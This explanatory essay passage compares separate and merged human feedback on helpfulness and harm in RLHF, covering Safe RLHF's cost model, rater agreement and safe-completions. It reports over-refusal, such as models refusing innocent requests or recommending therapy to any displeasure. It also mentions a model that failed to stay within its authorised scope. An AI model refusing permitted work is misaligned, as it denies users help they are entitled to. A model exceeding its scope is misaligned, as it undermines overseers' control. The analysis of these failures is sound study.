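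For a design like STAR, it matters which judgement influences the other. Suppose customers' irritation lowers the effectiveness score for pushing in from 10 to 4. This does little harm, because the social filter blocks the action anyway. The lower score would matter if the café later allowed pushing in, or if it also led the agent's model to score a similar action lower, such as joining the line.

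If judgements of effectiveness influence the social channel, the filter learns the wrong rule. In the busy café, customers object to 30% of violations and 5% of permissible actions, so a reproach raises the probability that an action was a violation from 50% to 86%. If slow service makes them press "unacceptable" after 15% of permissible actions, the same reproach raises the probability to only 67%. If they also forgive half of the violations they would otherwise object to, because the robot is quick at other times, they object to 15% of violations too. A reproach then leaves the probability at 50%, so the robot can't learn the norm from the social button, even though the button has its own label.

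### Feedback in words

A customer who can speak doesn't need two buttons to keep the two kinds of feedback apart. In "That was quick, but you can't push in", the first clause is clearly about effectiveness and the second about a social norm.

In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) distinguish *instructions*, which tell an agent what to do, from *descriptions*, which tell it what is good or bad. They studied both in a *contextual bandit*, a simplified form of reinforcement learning in which the agent's actions don't affect later situations. Instructions worked better when the agent had little autonomy, and descriptions when it had to act independently.

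For example, "Go to the end of the line" tells the café robot what to do for the present order, but it doesn't help once a delivery trolley blocks the line. "Pushing in is rude" still applies, so the robot can work out that it should wait by the window. *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* reports a related advantage in a simulated grid world, where a robot learned faster and performed better when teachers could say which rooms were acceptable instead of commenting on how to move through each one.

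Sumers and colleagues also designed a listener that accounts for why a speaker chose a particular sentence. In an experiment with people, their speaker model predicted what participants did, and the listener inferred the participants' reward functions. This is evidence that an agent can learn what people want from ordinary descriptions. But the listener inferred only one reward function, so it would need to store norms separately before it could use the difference between "rude" and "slow".

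Words can be as ambiguous as buttons. Someone who says "That was bad" hasn't said what was wrong, and "You can't stand there" might be about manners or about where the staff serve customers. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that a robot could ask people to clarify when they disagree about a norm. After an unclear complaint, the café robot could similarly ask, "Was that rude, or just slow?"

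## Does the separation help when language models are trained on human judgements?

A company that trains a language model can pay raters to judge helpfulness and harm separately, which seems to make their judgements more consistent. There is less evidence that it produces a better model, because most comparisons change several things at once.

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, usually has three steps. Raters compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A reward model learns to give higher scores to the answers they pick. The language model then writes many answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Reward-model training typically assumes, as MORAL does, that people usually, but not always, prefer the option with the higher score. Raters are expected to prefer answer A about 73% of the time if it scores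 1 point higher than answer B, and about 95% of the time if it scores 3 points higher.

### How far the comparison with norms goes

An answer is *helpful* if it gives the user what they asked for, which resembles effectiveness. It is *harmless* if it doesn't hurt anyone or help the user hurt someone, which resembles permissibility. Working instructions for a bank robbery are helpful but harmful, like pushing in at the café, and refusing to help with a birthday card is harmless but unhelpful, like waiting by the window.

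But raters differ from teammates because they don't have to live with the answers, and some start a conversation only to provoke a harmful reply. They may also be applying a researcher's written guide rather than demands they make of one another.

Harm also covers more than norm violations. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) used 14 categories of harm, from offensive language to financial crime, self-harm and misinformation about safety. A polite, sincere but wrong answer about mixing cleaning products could cause a poisoning without offending anyone in the conversation.

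Conversely, an agent can exceed its permissions without writing anything harmful. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become better at complex tasks but did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

### One reward model for both

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness separately but usually trained one reward model on both. For the helpfulness data, raters asked a language model for help and picked the more helpful of two answers. For the harmlessness data, raters tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful answer, which the researchers counted as the worse one.

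The researchers varied the training data from all helpfulness comparisons to all harmlessness comparisons, keeping the total at 42,000. Reward models trained on only one kind did far worse than chance on the other. A model that had learned nothing relevant to the other task would score near chance, so these models must have learned preferences that were often the reverse of what the other task required. For example, a model that has learned to favour refusals will usually pick the less helpful answer to an innocent question.

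Reward models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data learned to score both. Bai and colleagues suggest that such a model may first identify the kind of conversation and then score the answers accordingly. In that case, the request serves as a label, because a question about how to rob a bank is probably not in the helpfulness data. The café robot has no such clue, since customers judge both its speed and its manners when it does the same thing in the same place.

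Larger models did better with the mixture. When the researchers gave the harmlessness data ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in their smallest model (13 million parameters) but by only 1.5% in their largest (52 billion). The language models trained on both kinds of data were very helpful and much less harmful than those trained on helpfulness alone. This is good evidence that a single reward model can be enough if it is large and the requests make clear which judgement matters.

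Earlier in the project, however, many of the trained models gave the same exaggerated reply to every remotely sensitive question. For example, they recommended therapy to anyone who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had trained the models too much on harmlessness and too little on helpfulness. Models learn to refuse easily, and when the only aim is to avoid harm, few other responses do better.

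The way the researchers collected the data made this worse. Raters picked the more harmful answer, so the models learned what to avoid but not what a good reply to a dangerous request looks like. A café robot has the same problem when people reproach it for pushing in but don't tell it where to go. The researchers partly fixed the models' problem by training on a larger share of requests for help, and recommended that others ask raters to pick the better answer.

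### Two questions and a limit

Dai and colleagues kept the judgements apart throughout training. A rater first marked each answer as safe or unsafe, and could mark it safe only if it posed no risk in any of the 14 categories. The rater then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For the request "How to become a serial killer", a detailed answer would rank higher for helpfulness and a refusal higher for harmlessness.

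A reward model, R, learned from the helpfulness rankings. A separate *cost model*, C, learned from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels, so that harmful answers had positive costs and harmless ones had negative costs. The labels are needed to set the boundary between harmful and harmless, because rankings only compare answers. Adding 10 to every cost would leave the predicted rankings unchanged, even if it made every negative cost positive.

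The language model was then trained to be as helpful as possible while its average cost stayed within a limit:

maximise E[R(x, y)], subject to E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0

Here x is the request, y is the answer, and d sets how far below zero the average cost has to be. To solve this, Dai and colleagues used a *Lagrange multiplier*, λ, which acts as an adjustable penalty on cost:

maximise E[R(x, y)] − λ(E[C(x, y)] + d)

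After each step, the training program updates the multiplier:

ln λ_new = ln λ + αλ(E[C(x, y)] + d)

In the third round of training, λ started at 1, the learning rate α was 0.04 and d was 3, so the average cost had to be −3 or lower. Suppose the average was −1, which breaks the limit by 2. The update is then:

ln λ_new = 0 + 0.04 × 1 × 2 = 0.08

The new multiplier is e^0.08, or about 1.08, so cost now counts about 8% more against an answer. If the average cost then fell to −5, the next update would reduce the multiplier to about 0.99. The designer therefore doesn't have to guess in advance how large the penalty should be, although somebody still has to choose the limit.

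The limit applies to the average cost, so it is weaker than STAR's filter, which checks every action. Nine answers with a cost of −5 and one with a cost of +15 average exactly −3, so a model could comply while giving a very harmful answer one time in ten. Dai and colleagues first wrote the goal as a limit on every answer, but changed it to a limit on the average because reinforcement learning could not easily guarantee the stricter version.

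Later methods try to strengthen the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) keeps the separate reward and cost models but aims to guarantee, with high confidence, that the language model meets the safety constraint. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another method, RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs. This should make it harder for many safe answers to offset one terrible one.

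Three rounds of Safe RLHF reduced the share of harmful answers on Dai and colleagues' test requests from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human evaluators also found the final model more helpful than the original. But the second and third rounds added requests designed to expose the model's weaknesses, so these figures don't show how much of the improvement came from separating the judgements.

### Do separate questions make raters more consistent?

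To test the separation itself, Dai and colleagues took the answers from the first round and had raters give a single overall preference instead of two rankings. They compared how often raters agreed with one another:

| Question | Agreement among raters |
|---|---|
| Which answer is more helpful? | 69.00% |
| Which answer is safer? | 66.53% |
| Which answer is better overall? | 61.65% |

The differences are larger than they look, because two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time. Suppose there is always a right answer, and each rater independently picks it with probability a. Two raters then agree with probability:

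a² + (1 − a)²

On this assumption, the raters were right about 81% of the time on helpfulness, 79% on safety and 74% overall. However, there may be no right overall judgement. Two raters can agree that one answer is more helpful and the other is safer, but still disagree about which is better because they weigh the two qualities differently. Asking about helpfulness and safety separately removes this source of disagreement.

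In quality checks, the researchers also approved a larger share of the separate judgements (at least 90%) than of the merged ones (less than 80%).

However, separate questions don't guarantee good agreement. Bai and colleagues' raters also judged one quality at a time, yet agreed with the researchers only about 63% of the time. Those raters mostly relied on their own idea of what was helpful or harmful. Dai and colleagues instead wrote two guides, after learning that people might find the separation artificial and hard to understand. They also tested about 200 candidates against the researchers' answers and kept 70. The results show that selected and instructed raters can answer the two questions consistently, but we can't assume that customers in a café would do the same.

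Raters might still let an answer's harmfulness affect how they rank its helpfulness, which would be a halo effect. *BeaverTails* (2023), which describes the rating method that Dai and colleagues used, reports that the learned helpfulness score was not significantly correlated with the safety label. This is evidence against a strong halo effect but doesn't rule one out. A full answer to a dangerous request is often both more helpful and more harmful than a refusal, so one would expect some correlation, which raters' disapproval of harmful answers might have cancelled.

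### Did two models produce a better language model?

Dai and colleagues also trained a language model on the merged preferences. In GPT-4's evaluations, it became notably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. This comparison nearly isolates the effect of the separation, since both methods used the same first-round answers. But Safe RLHF also had the safety labels, the cost model and the moving multiplier, any of which could explain part of the difference.

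A second test kept the reward and cost models but replaced the multiplier with a fixed weight. Weights of 0.01, 0.5, 5, 10 and 100 improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than Safe RLHF, so using two models was not enough to match the full method.

In theory, a perfect learner would reach the same balance with a fixed weight equal to the multiplier's final value. The multiplier therefore probably helps because it reaches a suitable value and adapts during training. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) nevertheless proposes returning to a fixed penalty. Training one reward model on the two separate sets of rankings would have been a more informative test, because it would have shown whether the benefit came from asking two questions or from training two models.

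In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 reward models on a public dataset from Bai and colleagues' project, using two families of fairly small language models. They trained some only on the helpfulness data, some only on the harmlessness data, and some on both.

One of the tests, XSTest, includes dangerous requests that a model should refuse and innocent requests that merely sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. The reward model has to give the appropriate answer a higher score than the inappropriate one:

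| Training data | Correct when the model should refuse | Correct when it should answer | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 98.67% | 5.76% | 52.2% |
| Helpfulness only | 11.51% | 91.36% | 51.4% |
| Both | 86.08% | 63.91% | 75.0% |

The mixed model was worse than each specialist at what that specialist did best. It had seen both sets of data, so its weaker results were not due to having fewer examples. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that the two objectives interfere, and they found a similar pattern on many other tasks.

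But the mixed model looks much better in the last column. The harmlessness specialist almost always favoured refusing and the helpfulness specialist almost always favoured answering, so on average neither did much better than chance. Using them together would require a rule for which one to trust on each request, and most of the difficulty is in learning that rule.

This also affects how to interpret *behavioural retention*, one of the paper's main measures. It is the percentage of cases the mixed model got right, out of those that at least one specialist got right. It averaged about 62% on harmlessness tasks and 57% on helpfulness tasks. If two models always disagreed, one of them would be right in every case, even if neither could tell a dangerous request from an innocent one. Low retention therefore shows that mixing loses something, but not that two separate models would make better decisions.

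Tanwar and Atanasova also looked for the cause inside the networks. The specialists shared about half of the neurons that mattered most to them, compared with 30% in a random baseline. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed model lowered its accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks, while switching off those that mattered to only one specialist lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

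The researchers then copied the activity of the shared neurons from each specialist into the mixed model. On harmlessness tasks, activity from the two specialists tended to push the results in opposite directions. On helpfulness tasks, the researchers found almost no consistent pattern, so the evidence of a conflict inside the network is stronger for harmlessness than for helpfulness. Bai and colleagues found that mixing caused fewer problems for larger reward models, so the interference may also be weaker in models much larger than these.

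### When one signal is missing

Removing one of the signals is an easier experiment than merging them. *Identify, Classify, Act* (2026) removed each in turn from the training of a model that learns which instructions to follow when it reads outside data. The model refused too much without the reward for following harmless instructions, and complied too much without the reward for rejecting harmful ones. The paper concludes that neither signal can replace the other. These results show that the model needed both kinds of information, but not that it needed them as separate signals.

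A model that is already helpful may also need less feedback on helpfulness. *Don't Walk the Line* (2025) trained existing assistants using only a safety classifier's judgements. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, lost 34% of its helpfulness score. The larger ones became less harmful without needing a helpfulness reward, although they became less helpful on harmful requests. Similarly, a café robot that already knew how to fetch coffee might be able to learn manners from a single button.

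*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a compromise between separate and merged feedback. Its developers trained a helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers and a safety model on 106,000 requests with answers labelled safe or unsafe, and assigned each general request to one dataset or the other. This avoids adding two scores together, but it works badly for requests that need both judgements, such as a chemistry question that could come from a student or a poisoner.

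### What over-refusal costs

*Over-refusal* is refusing a harmless request, much like a social filter blocking an acceptable action. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports that safety training let two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters resist more than 90% of attacks, but also made them refuse more than 20% of requests that only seemed toxic.

How much this matters depends on how common such requests are. Suppose that out of 1,000 requests, 10 are dangerous, 50 only sound dangerous and the rest are plainly innocent. A model that refuses 90% of the dangerous requests and 20% of those that only sound dangerous will refuse 9 dangerous requests and 10 harmless ones, so more than half of its refusals would be mistakes.

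*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes over-refusal to harmless words and phrases in harmful training examples. If these examples often contain the word "shoot", a model may learn to refuse a question about how to shoot a portrait. The café robot made a similar mistake when a large penalty for pushing in lowered its score for any movement towards the counter. A separate harmlessness model would not by itself prevent over-refusal, because that model could learn the same false cue from the same examples.

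Counting refusals also underestimates how much usefulness is lost to safety training. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compared answers before and after safety training in several languages. For requests close to the boundary between safe and unsafe, refusals explained most of the lost usefulness. In other tests, the refusal rate barely changed, but the answers still got worse in ways that only side-by-side comparisons revealed.

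Some loss of helpfulness is justified, though. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) found that more than 30% of a model's answers to safety-related requests received the lowest helpfulness score, 1 out of 5. A model that rightly refuses a request will score low on doing what the user asked, so it is more useful to ask whether it could have offered something better than a bare refusal.

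### Written rules and partial answers

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do this. An earlier model, o3, had learned either to comply or to refuse. Given two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks from a distance, it answered the neutral one in full and refused the one that sounded more suspicious. GPT-5 can also give a partial answer that leaves out the dangerous details, or refuse and suggest a safe alternative.

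Each category of request has a written policy. During training, one score, s, measures how well an answer complies with the policy, from 0 for a severe violation to 1 for full compliance. Another, h, measures helpfulness from 0 to 1, and gives credit for useful alternatives as well as for doing what the user asked. The reward is their product:

r = h × s

Some invented scores for a request with both innocent and dangerous uses show the effect:

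| Answer | Helpfulness, h | Safety, s | Reward, r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| General advice | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |
| General advice with one borderline detail | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

General advice earns far more than a bare refusal, so the reward encourages the model to offer safe help where it can. If s could only be 0 or 1, helpfulness would count only when the answer was permissible, as in the conditional reward that worked for the café robot. But s can also take values in between, so a slightly unsafe answer can score higher than a fully safe one, as in the last row. That is reasonable if the borderline detail is trivial, but it means the reward doesn't enforce the policy as a strict limit.

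The written rules replace the rater's personal opinion as the basis for the safety score. A separate signal is still needed, and training still calculates the safety score separately before multiplying.

Yuan and colleagues compared two models with the same architecture and amount of safety training, one trained by the old method and one by the new. They tested both on about 9,000 requests from ChatGPT. The model trained on partial answers was safer on requests with both innocent and dangerous uses, about equally safe on the others, and more helpful when its answers were safe. This is a well-controlled test of the new method as a whole, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the separate scores, because the new method also introduced graded violations and credit for alternatives.

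The helpfulness results leave out unsafe answers. This is sensible, but it means that part of the reported gain in helpfulness may be a gain in safety. Suppose the older model answers half of the ambiguous requests in full, which is unsafe but scores 4 out of 4 for helpfulness, and refuses the other half, which scores 1. Its reported helpfulness is 1, because only the refusals count. If the newer model gives every user a safe partial answer that scores 3, it appears to be 2 points more helpful, but the average difference across all answers is only half a point.

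*ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more cautious approach. The model refuses the same requests as before, but its refusals now include an explanation and a constructive alternative. The café robot could similarly keep waiting when the line is blocked, but tell the staff that it has come to collect an order.
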